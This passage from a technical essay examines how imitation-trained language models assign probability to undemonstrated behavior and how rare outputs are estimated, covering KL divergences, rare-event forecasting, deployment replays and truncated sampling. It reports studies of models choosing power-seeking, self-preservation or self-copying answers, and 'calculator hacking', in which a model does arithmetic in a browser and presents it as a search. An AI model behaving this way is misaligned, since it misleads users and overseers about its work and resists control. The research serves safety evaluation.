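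The measured results are compatible with mixing but don't demonstrate it. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter student under three divergences and tested it on tool use and programming. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Training | Tool use | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original student) | 18.7 | 41.5 |
| Forward KL | 21.7 | 40.7 |
| Reverse KL | 22.2 | 48.1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 25.7 | 44.7 |

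Forward KL had the lowest average of the three in both areas and left the student slightly worse at programming than before, but on one of the three tool-use benchmarks it scored slightly higher than reverse KL, 26.2 against 25.9. These scores measure only how often the student succeeds, so they don't show how it fails. A student that covers every strategy also copies the teachers' weaker solutions, which would lower its score even if it never mixed two of them. Counting the mismatched calls would settle the question and should be feasible, since one of the benchmarks already compares the argument names, types and values in every call with the correct ones.

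### Corrupted versions of normal text

Nobody knows the true probability of a sentence in human text, so it is hard to tell which sentences a model makes too probable. LeBrun and colleagues avoided this problem by using a language model as the demonstrator. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 network on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language in which they could compute the exact probability of any sentence. They then trained new models on samples of this language and compared the new models' probabilities with the exact ones.

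The artificial language isn't good English. For example, one of its sentences names a woman's husband Elizabeth Bailey. But the network defines what is correct in this experiment, so the learner misplaces probability only when it gives a sentence more probability than the network does.

After training on a million sentences, the learners gave new sentences from the language too little probability on average, and the shortfall was largest for the rarest sentences. LeBrun and colleagues measured the error as log Q(x) − log P(x). Its average over sentences drawn from P is −KL(P||Q), which is negative for every imperfect model, so an average shortfall was expected. The informative results are which sentences lose the most probability and where it goes.

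To find out where the missing probability goes, they took 500,000 new sentences from the language and corrupted each one 30 times in succession, each time randomly swapping two tokens or deleting, inserting or replacing one. This produced 15 million sentences at increasing distances from normal text. The learner gave too little probability to the uncorrupted sentences, about the right amount to those with some corruption, and too much to those with more. It also gave too much probability to strings of randomly chosen tokens. None of the missing probability went to the common sentences.

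These are errors in the probabilities of single sentences, so they don't directly give the off-support mass. A sentence can be a thousand times too probable and still never occur. But corrupted sentences are so numerous that their errors can add up. A 20-token sentence, with a vocabulary of 50,000, has about a million versions that differ in one token. If the language gives each version a billionth of the original's probability, together they have 0.1% of it. If a learner makes each version ten times too probable, together they have 1%. Measuring the total would require drawing sentences from the learner and checking them against the language. LeBrun and colleagues instead checked sentences they had constructed.

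LeBrun and colleagues continued training the learner on 500,000 new sentences per round until it had seen 30 million. Its errors fell at first and then leveled off. The test with corrupted sentences used the learner as it was at the end of this training.

Limited capacity can't explain these errors, since the medium GPT-2 learner had the same architecture and size as its target. LeBrun and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 smaller than the target on a million sentences. Its errors were only slightly larger, and the difference was mostly within the statistical uncertainty. In this experiment, the amount of data or the training procedure therefore seems to have mattered more than capacity. They expect natural language to be harder to learn, because there the learner doesn't share its target's architecture and size.

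The learners also made larger errors when the demonstrator was more predictable. LeBrun and colleagues made four versions of the language, from quite repetitive to nearly random, by adjusting how strongly the network favored its most probable tokens. They conclude that models like the learners spread probability too evenly over possible sentences. If so, a careful demonstrator with regular habits would be harder to copy in this respect than an erratic one.

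The experiment's small scale limits what we can conclude from it about current systems. Its thirty million sentences, each at most 128 tokens long, total less than 4 billion tokens, or about 1% of the Pile. The Pythia models, which trained on the whole Pile, also spread their probability too widely after the tag "<type>", but Izzo didn't examine whether the excess went to corrupted text.

### Errors that readers notice

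Another way to find out what kinds of behavior receive the misplaced probability is to have people read a model's output and mark its errors. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) did this on a large scale in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, for models that are now several generations old. They gave each model the first sentence of a news article from January 2020 and had it write the next paragraph, of 80 to 145 tokens. Ten trained readers marked the errors in each paragraph without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They marked more than 41,000 passages in about 1,300 paragraphs.

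The table shows the errors that readers marked in text from GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. Each count is the average for 50 paragraphs. Ten readers marked each paragraph, so one error can count several times. The examples come from the definitions of the error categories and the readers' training material.

| Error | Marks per 50 paragraphs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Off the subject | 167 | A paragraph about dentists after an opening about dogs |
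| Grammar and usage | 126 | "Emoticons" in place of "emotions" |
| Repetition | 115 | Poor service "or service that is bad" |
| Incoherence | 97 | A mother who draws a map on her toast |
| Self-contradiction | 61 | Amtrak plans layoffs but has no plans to cut hours |
| Against common sense | 39 | A dress made at a spa |
| False fact | 14 | Justin Trudeau as prime minister of Japan |
| Arithmetic | 9 | £1,000 converted to $18,868 |

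Most of these errors combine normal parts. "Prime minister", "Japan" and "Justin Trudeau" are all common in news articles, and only the combination is wrong. Before choosing each token, the program discarded the least probable options, up to a total probability of 4%. Errors still occurred, which suggests that many of them came from individually plausible words.

A marked error may be something people also write, since readers marked errors in human paragraphs too, most often for straying from the subject. One of the researchers checked a sample of the marks on human text and on text from GPT-3 at its best setting, where it always took the most probable token and a penalty discouraged repeated words. The researcher judged about 48% of the marks on GPT-3's text to be real errors, against 9% for the human text. The proportion was probably higher at GPT-3's looser settings, but Dou and colleagues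 didn't check this.

GPT-3 made fewer factual, common-sense and coherence errors than the smaller models, but it was no better at staying on the subject, arithmetic or grammar. The smallest model, with 117 million parameters, contradicted itself least. Dou and colleagues attribute this to its text being so incoherent that it rarely made a claim clear enough to contradict. Some kinds of undemonstrated behavior can therefore become more common as a model's writing becomes more coherent.

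The categories also limit what the readers could find. The readers were looking for faults in a single paragraph. If a model had pursued a strange aim in clear prose, the readers might have marked the text as off-topic or not marked it at all.

### Coherent behavior that no person shows

The errors so far are mostly local, such as an extra finger or a wrong name. A model could also follow a long, competent and purposeful course of action that no person would take. The usual argument that this almost never happens treats each departure from human behavior as a separate accident. If a model departs with probability one in a thousand at every step, the chance of ten departures in a row is

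(1/1,000)¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰

At that rate, even a trillion attempts would almost certainly not produce a single case.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but each token a language model writes depends on its earlier output, so one departure changes the probability of the next. Most documents also continue in the way they began, and a model that copies them learns to do the same. Training does little to bring the model back to normal behavior after a departure, because the loss is averaged over situations in the recordings, and an undemonstrated step often leads to a situation the recordings don't contain.

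Suppose that a model starts to depart at a given step with probability one in a thousand and continues at each later step with probability c. The chance of ten departures in a row from that point is then c⁹/1,000:

| Chance of continuing (c) | Ten departures in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent slips) | 10⁻³⁰ |
| 0.5 | 2 in a million |
| 0.9 | 4 in 10,000 |
| 0.99 | 9 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

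If c equals 1, the departure continues to the end, and its probability doesn't shrink with length.

Log loss also penalizes the two patterns very differently. Suppose two models write texts of 1,000 steps, and each departs from the demonstrator at an average of one step in a thousand. Model A has an independent 0.1% chance of departing at each step. Model B writes 99.9% of its texts normally and departs at every step of the other 0.1%.

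| | Model A (independent slips) | Model B (persistent departure) |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with any departure | 63% | 0.1% |
| Average departures in an affected text | 1.6 | 1,000 |
| Forward KL for a whole text | 1.0 nat | 0.001 nats |

The forward KL is −log(1 − e), where e is the share of texts with any departure. Both models make the same number of departures overall, but model B's are concentrated in far fewer texts, so its penalty is a thousand times smaller. Training therefore pushes much less strongly against a rare persistent departure than against the same number of scattered slips.

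A weak penalty doesn't explain why a model would have such a tendency. The tendency may come from the same independent choice of parts that produced the mismatched letters. Suppose a company's billing clerks know customers' home addresses but never sell anything, while its salespeople write persuasive letters but never see an address. If a limited model represents "knows the address" and "wants to sell" as separate traits and chooses them independently, it will sometimes write a sales letter that uses the customer's address to apply pressure. Every sentence could be fluent and serve the same purpose, although nobody at the company has written such a letter. Because these traits last for the whole letter, the model chooses the undemonstrated combination only once.

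This example shows that the mechanism can produce coherent behavior, but not that it does so in trained models. Real networks may link such traits much better than the model in this example does. Human text also already demonstrates many coherent and harmful plans, since people carry them out or write novels about them. An experimenter would therefore have to rule out that a suspicious text copies something people write.

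The existing measurements provide little evidence either way. LeBrun and colleagues tested whether errors accumulate evenly with length by multiplying the average error per token by the number of tokens in a sentence. The actual errors for long sentences were larger than this, so they conclude that accumulation alone doesn't explain the larger errors on long, rare sentences. But the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages whether or not the errors are independent. The result shows that tokens in long sentences have larger errors, but it doesn't show that one error leads to another. The sentences also came from the artificial language, not the learner, so they contain none of the learner's own departures from it. The corrupted sentences don't help either, because random changes almost never produce a coherent plan.

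Dou and colleagues observed a harmless kind of persistence. The smaller GPT-2 models tended to repeat words and phrases, while GPT-3 stayed on one idea and rephrased it for longer than a human writer would. The texts they collected are too few and too short to reveal anything rarer. They had 206 paragraphs from GPT-3 at its loosest setting, and a departure that dominated one text in a thousand would be missing from 81% of samples of that size.

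An artificial language would allow a direct test of whether a learner's departures are independent slips or persist. The experimenter would have the learner write many long texts and mark each token to which the language gives almost no probability. If the slips are independent, a mark is as likely after another mark as after normal text, whereas persistent departures produce long runs of marks. The test requires the language's true probabilities, which LeBrun and colleagues' set-up supplies.

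The true probabilities of human text are unknown, but an experimenter could insert one undemonstrated step into a normal text and measure how soon a model returns to normal. This would estimate c, but not how often the model departs from normal text on its own.

An experimenter could test whether a model's behavior has a purpose by changing the circumstances partway through. Long runs alone wouldn't show one, since a model that repeats one sentence forever also departs persistently from human behavior. If the model that writes the sales letters lost access to the address, a model only repeating a pattern would carry on as before or break down, while one pursuing the sale would look for another way to apply pressure. Repeating the test with networks of several sizes, all trained on the same data, would show whether limited capacity makes purposeful behavior more common.

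## How often sampling reaches undemonstrated behavior

Training can leave rare departures from demonstrated behavior in a model because log loss barely penalizes them. Whether anyone sees one depends on how many outputs people sample.

### Expected events and the chance of at least one

Let p be the probability that an output shows a certain behavior, and let N be the number of outputs. The expected number of events is Np. If the outputs are independent, each one avoids the behavior with probability 1 − p, so the chance of at least one event is

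1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For small p, this is very close to 1 − e^(−Np). Because p is the probability for a whole output, it already includes the small risks that add up over many tokens.

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). If each of them received one output a week, the numbers would be:

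| p | Expected events per week | Chance of at least one per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,200 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 12 | 99.999% |
| 1 in a billion | 1.2 | 70% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.12 | 11% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0012 | 0.12% |

One output per user is a low estimate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) puts the use of language models at billions of queries a day. At two billion a day, an output with a probability of one in a billion per query would occur 14 times a week on average. OpenAI's newer "dots" agents also act without waiting for a user's request, which adds to the number of outputs.

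The expected number of events and the chance of at least one are nearly equal only when both are small. Angell and colleagues treat them as equal in an example with a million queries a day and a probability of one in a million per query. The average is one event a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%.

The formula for the average holds even if the outputs are not independent, but the formula for the chance of at least one event requires independence. Suppose the behavior always affected 1,000 users at once, perhaps because they had all pasted in the same popular prompt. An average of 1.2 events a week would then mean one cluster of 1,000 about every 16 years.

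### What clean tests rule out

Developers usually look for a rare behavior by testing the model many times. If none of n independent tests shows the behavior, p is probably small, and a simple rule gives an upper limit. A model with probability p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if a model passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.3%. A model with that failure rate would still pass all 1,000 tests 5% of the time, and at 1.2 billion outputs a week it would produce 3.6 million failures a week. Lowering the limit to one in a billion takes three billion clean tests. For the surgical robot policy with 20 clean runs, the rule gives a limit of 15%, close to the exact 14%.

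Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, also point out that a test sample without any events looks the same whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. At 1.2 billion outputs a week, an event would occur about every eight weeks at the first probability and about once in 1.6 billion years at the second.

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in use. Researchers often choose test questions because they are difficult or likely to cause failures, so the failure rate on a test set can be far from the rate among ordinary users.

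### Risk that depends on the input

The probability p, treated so far as a single number, varies greatly between inputs. Suppose one query in 10 million triggers a behavior 1% of the time and no other query ever does. The average probability is one in a billion, as in the middle row of the table. A test with 1,000 random queries would include no such query 99.99% of the time. But a user who found one and sent it 100 times would have a 63% chance of seeing the behavior. If such queries became ten times as common, the expected number of events would rise from 1.2 to 12 a week without any change to the model.

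Angell and colleagues measured such differences on five open models with safety training, using 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. They first had each model answer every request once, always choosing the most probable next token. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

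An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and at this scale even rare mistakes matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of the requests would get at least one false flag. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge makes mistakes less often than that. A rate of one in 50,000 would be enough to explain all of Olmo's 17.9%, but only a small part of Llama's 74%.

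Small changes in wording also changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick the target model. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer. For the most effective rewording, the chance was 19%. A low estimate for one phrasing is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low for others.

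### Forecasting the most dangerous queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of queries to predict how dangerous the worst query in a much larger set will be. It starts with each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's output shows the behavior when it receives that query. This probability distinguishes a query that would elicit the behavior once in a thousand tries from one that would elicit it once in a billion, which a single output cannot do.

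In most of the tests, the behavior is producing one fixed sentence that contains a key fact about a dangerous substance. Multiplying the model's probabilities for the sentence's tokens gives the elicitation probability without sampling.

The extreme quantile Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. In a test with 900 queries, the highest elicitation probability is a rough estimate of Q(900) and the tenth highest a rough estimate of Q(90). Among 90,000 queries, the highest will probably be close to Q(90,000), which the 900-query test is too small to estimate directly.

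To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher p gives a higher score. They assume that the highest scores behave like the tail of a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for the largest of many random values. In that tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is a straight line:

log(share of queries that score above ψ) = aψ + b

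The slope a is negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. For a deployment with n queries, they set the share to 1/n, solve the equation for ψ, and convert the result back into a probability.

The straight line implies that each tenfold increase in n multiplies log Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose that in a test with 900 queries, the line gives log Q(90) = −20 and log Q(900) = −14. The factor is 0.7, and the forecast continues as follows:

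| n | log Q(n) | Probability for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 90 (test) | −20 | 1 in 485 million |
| 900 (test) | −14 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 9,000 (forecast) | −9.8 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 90,000 (forecast) | −6.9 | 1 in 950 |

No query in the test is likely to produce the sentence in a reasonable number of tries, but the forecast for 90,000 queries includes one that would produce it after about a thousand tries. The forecast is sensitive to the slope because the ten highest scores cover only one tenfold range, and the forecast extends their line over two more. If the factor were 0.8 instead of 0.7, the last row would be 1 in 7,800, about an eighth of the original forecast.

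Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest of many random values provably approaches one of three distributions, including the Gumbel. Jones and colleagues choose the Gumbel by analogy with the regular way a language model's loss falls as its training grows. This is an intuition rather than a proof, so the evidence for the method is mainly how well it works in tests.

### How accurate the forecasts are

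For the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, had a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries on each of ten chemical and nine biological topics. This version was trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. The researchers then used small samples of the queries to forecast the worst query in larger samples, where they could check the forecast.

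Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sample sizes, the share was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the 28% of forecasts outside the factor of ten must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Most forecasts were useful, but a minority were badly wrong, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which ones.

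A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a developer may release a model based on them.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries above a fixed level of risk, such as those that elicit a key word at least half of the time. In these tests, no query in the small sample was above that level. The Gumbel forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average, and the simpler method's forecasts by a factor of 2,000 or more.

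Another of their measures, aggregate risk, replaces the single p of the earlier formula with a separate elicitation probability for each query:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

Jones and colleagues found that when a model gives one output for each of N queries, the chance that at least one query leads to the behavior can be high even if the probability is low for every individual query. Their forecasts, for up to 500,000 queries, had an average error of about a factor of 20.

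Relying on a fixed sentence is a weakness because a model can convey the same fact in many other words. Angell and colleagues criticize this shortcut, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge the problem. In a smaller experiment, they drew 100 to 500 outputs per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

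They also tested choices they describe as power-seeking, self-preservation or an attempt by the model to copy itself elsewhere. The inputs for this test were 100,000 different instructions that gave the model a role, such as sales assistant or health adviser, and the model chose between two answers to a written scenario. The forecast probability of the bad answer was off by 0.05 on average. When no instruction in the small sample made the bad answer more likely than the other, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

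All of these tests drew the small and large samples from the same source. In real use, people change their questions, and some deliberately search for inputs that work. The tests also covered at most three orders of magnitude, while extrapolating from 900 queries to 1.2 billion would cover six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at such scales, but no one can afford the experiment to check this.

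### Outputs too rare to sample

Forecasting from a small sample still requires the probability of the behavior for each query, and ordinary sampling may be far too slow to estimate it. Importance sampling is faster. The experimenter samples from an altered model that shows the behavior more often, then weights each occurrence by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

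Suppose the original model shows a behavior once in 10,000 outputs and the altered model once in ten. If the alteration makes every such output 1,000 times as probable, each occurrence has a weight of 1/1,000. In 500 outputs from the altered model, the experimenter sees about 50 occurrences, so the estimated rate for the original model is 50 × 1/1,000 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 outputs from the original model would contain no occurrence 95% of the time.

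Angell and colleagues made the altered models by adding a vector for harmful behavior to the network's internal activity. They matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. They also used the estimates to forecast the worst query among new ones, but this was an easy test. They randomly split 7,725 reworded requests into 30% for fitting and 70% for checking, so the checking set was only about twice as large as the fitting set, and both contained versions of the same requests.

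Importance sampling can leave out part of a behavior's probability without any sign in the sample. This happens when the altered model never produces one of the ways in which the original model shows the behavior.

Wu and Hilton studied the problem in a setting where they could check every estimate. They gave random inputs made of independently chosen tokens to language models with one, two and four layers, and measured how often a model ranked a particular token first as its next word. They found the true probabilities from more than four billion runs for each type of input, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then tested how well each method estimated these probabilities from only about 65,000 runs, in which ordinary sampling would usually miss the event entirely.

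Two of the methods use importance sampling, altering the inputs rather than the model. The others, called activation extrapolation, don't search for examples of the event. In the better of these, the experimenter records the network's last hidden vector for each run and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,000 vectors into about four billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would make the token the network's top prediction.

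Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a use for extrapolation, because importance sampling needs examples of the event and some events are practically impossible to find. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code designed to be irreversible. We can estimate the probability of a chosen code by treating the output as random, even though nobody could find an input that produces it. Their extrapolation method can be inaccurate because uncorrelated parts need not be independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns of this and reports that the resulting errors mostly make rare events appear too probable.

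Wu and Hilton studied a very simple behavior, the output of a single token, in tiny models given unnatural inputs. Later methods deal with longer outputs. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) change a model's weights until it produces the event often, then apply importance sampling. Unlike Angell and colleagues, they need no starting examples of the event. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events rarer than one in 10 million, they needed only 128 outputs per estimate from the smaller model after adjusting its weights. On average, 95% of repeated estimates for an event were then within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

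In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behavior from a model's answers alone, so they could test commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They divide a rare event into steps, each common enough to measure with few prompts. If 10% of prompts lead to a long answer, 10% of those to a very long one, and 10% of those to an extremely long one, then one prompt in 1,000 leads to an extremely long answer. But a program generates the prompts from random numbers, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often a behavior occurs in real use.

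### Replaying real conversations

Developers have records of real use, which solve part of this problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) removed the last response from users' conversations with earlier OpenAI models and had a new model write a replacement. An automated grader then checked the new responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

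OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares predicted rates with the real ones after each release and reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed the predictions before looking at the real rates. The replay predictions were more accurate than assuming no change in rate for 11 of the 20 behaviors. Among the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were more accurate for 8.

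Williams and colleagues made their largest prediction error on a behavior they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic and presents it as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live system.

Replays measure common misbehavior well, but like any sample, they can miss rare behavior. OpenAI states that the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 1.2 billion outputs a week, behavior at that rate would occur 6,000 times a week. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, but at that volume it would occur about 120 times a week. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky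 conversations and correcting for it afterwards, which would combine real usage with importance sampling.

### A rare output is not the same as an undemonstrated one

These methods estimate how probable an output is under the model's distribution Q, but none of them measures the demonstrator's distribution P, which determines whether the output is undemonstrated. The behaviors that Jones and colleagues forecast are rare in the model's outputs but may well be present in its training text. Many novels have characters who seek power, and textbooks and websites explain dangerous chemistry, so a model that recites a synthesis route is copying something people wrote.

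Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, note that undesirable outputs are often common in freshly trained models and become improbable only after post-training. In such cases, the probability of a dangerous answer mainly reflects how completely post-training suppressed something the model had learned from people. Jones and colleagues also tested two base models, which are closer to pure imitators. But the fixed sentences they used state facts that people have written down, so a high probability for one of them would not be a leak onto undemonstrated behavior.

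Undemonstrated behavior can also be common. The trigram model writes "out of his mind" about women half of the time, so ten ordinary samples would usually reveal it.

A few of the measured behaviors probably have little precedent in human text. Eshra and colleagues measured answers that repeat themselves at great length, which few people would write, but they used unnatural prompts on models that had already been through post-training. Calculator hacking is another candidate, since people rarely do sums in a browser and pass them off as research. Williams and colleagues class it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in how its training rewards it. The rate of calculator hacking therefore shows an effect of reinforcement learning rather than how much probability an imitator puts on undemonstrated behavior.

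### An experiment that would measure off-support mass

A direct measurement requires a demonstrator whose probabilities the experimenter can compute, such as the GPT-2 network used by LeBrun and colleagues. The experimenter then uses those probabilities to score texts that the learner writes.

The experimenter must first define the support. At each step of a text, the experimenter marks the demonstrator's least probable tokens, adding more as long as their combined probability stays at or below two in a billion. The support is the set of texts with no marked tokens. A text of 500 tokens gives the demonstrator 500 chances to produce a marked token, so at most one in a million of its texts falls outside the support.

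The experimenter then trains several networks on the same sample of the demonstrator's texts. One is the same size as the demonstrator and the others are smaller. Each network generates a million texts, and a program calculates the share that contain a marked token, so no one has to judge which texts look wrong. This share is the network's off-support mass.

If the program finds 300 such texts from a small network and 40 from the one that matches the demonstrator, their off-support masses are 0.03% and 0.004%. The larger network's class contains the demonstrator, so its 40 texts must come from limited data or unfinished training. Repeating the test with more data and longer training would show how much of the difference is due to capacity. If the larger network's off-support mass kept falling while the small network's leveled off, the small network's remaining mass would be due to limited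 capacity.

If a million texts contained no marked token, the rule of three would put an upper bound of three in a million on the off-support mass. The method of Yang and colleagues could estimate smaller probabilities, since a program can recognize a marked token exactly and they have already tested models of a similar size.

Marked tokens would not identify every undemonstrated text, because a text could consist entirely of slightly unlikely tokens, none of them marked, and still be unlike anything the demonstrator writes. The experimenter can detect many such texts by checking whether their average log loss under the demonstrator falls outside the range for the demonstrator's own texts.

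Nobody can compute P for people, but the rules of some activities determine part of its support. Online chess servers reject illegal moves, so their records of human games contain none. An experimenter could train networks of several sizes on these records and add up the probability each gives to illegal moves. Each network's total would be a lower bound on its off-support mass, because there may also be legal moves that no person would play.

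## How truncation, further training and selection change the rate

Few released systems sample directly from the distribution learned by maximum likelihood. Most developers discard unlikely tokens during sampling, which usually makes undemonstrated behavior rarer. They also train the model further after imitation training, which can make such behavior rarer if the training penalizes it. Some have a program choose among several outputs, which can make undemonstrated behavior far more common.

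### Discarding unlikely tokens

Truncated sampling removes some tokens at each step and scales up the probabilities of the rest to sum to one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's.

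Suppose a model has to complete "I take my coffee with", and only five words have any probability:

| | milk | sugar | cream | gravel | cardamom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 31% | 13% | 0% | 6% |
| Model | 48% | 30% | 13% | 5% | 4% |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 52.7% | 33.0% | 14.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Nucleus, 95% | 50.0% | 31.3% | 13.5% | 5.2% | 0% |
| Min-p, 10% | 50.0% | 31.3% | 13.5% | 5.2% | 0% |

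Top-k removes gravel, but also cardamom, which 6% of people use. Milk, sugar and cream add up to 91%, so the nucleus rule includes a fourth word, gravel, to reach 95%. The min-p cutoff is a tenth of the top word's 48%, or 4.8%, which gravel just passes. Nucleus and min-p both drop cardamom and make gravel slightly more common than before. Probability alone can't separate a rare human habit from misplaced probability. Because the model ranks gravel above cardamom, no other setting of these rules would remove gravel and keep cardamom.

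The rules differ more when many options are equally likely. If each of 1,000 surnames has a 0.1% probability of coming next, top-k with k = 3 keeps three of them, the nucleus rule keeps 950 and min-p keeps all 1,000.

Truncation works best against rare slips in long texts. With a 1-in-10,000 chance of an undemonstrated token at each step, 4.9% of 500-token texts contain one. If truncation removes nine tenths of that probability, the share falls to 0.5%. But truncation also rules out a larger share of human texts as length grows. Suppose people choose a token below the cutoff 2% of the time, independently at each step. The truncated model can then produce only about one in 24,000 of their 500-token texts.

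Errors to which the model assigns high probability survive truncation at any reasonable cutoff. The trigram model would still write "out of his mind" when describing half of the women. Many errors also survived truncation in the GPT-3 paragraphs that Dou and colleagues collected.

Extreme truncation produces undemonstrated behavior of its own. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a program that always picks the more probable side writes 100 heads in a row, which real flips practically never produce, even though each head is an ordinary result. Meister and colleagues cite a similar finding from machine translation, where the single most probable output was usually an empty string. They propose keeping the tokens whose log loss is closest to the model's expected log loss at that step. In tests on summaries and stories, this method matched the quality of top-k and nucleus sampling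 and produced fewer degenerate repetitions. But it too relies only on the model's own probabilities, so it would still favor gravel over cardamom in the coffee example.

### Breadth against validity

A theoretical result suggests that the difficulty with cardamom is not specific to truncation. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) study a learner that receives random valid strings from an unknown infinite language in a known collection. The learner is consistent if, given enough examples, it produces only valid strings it has not seen, and it has breadth if it can produce all such strings. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, for most collections of languages, no learner from a large class, including every program that writes one token at a time, can achieve both.

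In an invented example, a clerk numbers tickets with all the even numbers and also with the odd numbers, either up to some limit or without any limit. After thousands of tickets, the highest odd number on record is 1,001. A learner that writes only even numbers never makes a mistake, but it lacks breadth because it leaves out the odd ones. A learner that assumes the odd numbers stop at 1,001 may leave out valid tickets, and one that assumes they continue may produce invalid ones. More examples can raise the highest odd number, but they can never show that there is no limit. Whatever rule the learner follows, there is a case in which it never settles on the right answer.

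Kalavasis and colleagues relate breadth to a finite forward KL and validity to a finite reverse KL. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already shown that validity alone is achievable for any countable collection of languages, and Kalavasis and colleagues add that the chance of failure can fall exponentially with the number of examples. A learner whose set of possible outputs eventually stops changing cannot also achieve breadth, even if it may leave out a finite number of valid strings. Kleinberg and Wei later designed an algorithm that eventually makes no mistakes and still covers a substantial part of the language.

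The theorem gives little information about rates. It counts a string as possible if its probability is above zero, so a model that would produce an invalid ticket once in 10³⁰ attempts fails the theorem's standard. The theorem also does not depend on limited capacity, because the right language is among the candidates and the learner lacks the information to identify it.

Negative examples supply that information. Kalavasis and colleagues show that a learner given both valid and invalid strings can achieve consistency and breadth together for every countable collection. The learner in the ticket example could assume that there is no limit until someone marks an odd number as wrong. Similarly, a person who marks "gravel" as wrong gives the model information that its probabilities don't contain. Kalavasis and colleagues see this as a theoretical reason to train models with human feedback after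 they have learned to imitate.

### Distillation with reverse KL

Reverse KL penalizes undemonstrated behavior much more heavily than forward KL does. If the demonstrator shows some behavior once in a million cases and the model shows it in 1% of cases, this adds about 0.01 nats to forward KL, but reverse KL is at least 0.08 nats. If the demonstrator shows the behavior once in a trillion cases, reverse KL is at least 0.22 nats, while the forward penalty is practically unchanged.

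Reverse KL requires probabilities that recordings of people don't contain, but a larger model acting as a teacher can supply them. MiniLLM, a 2023 method, applied reverse KL to language models this way. Wang and colleagues describe on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text the student wrote, as a standard part of post-training and cite its use for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. In their own programming tests, the student trained with reverse KL outscored the one trained with forward KL.

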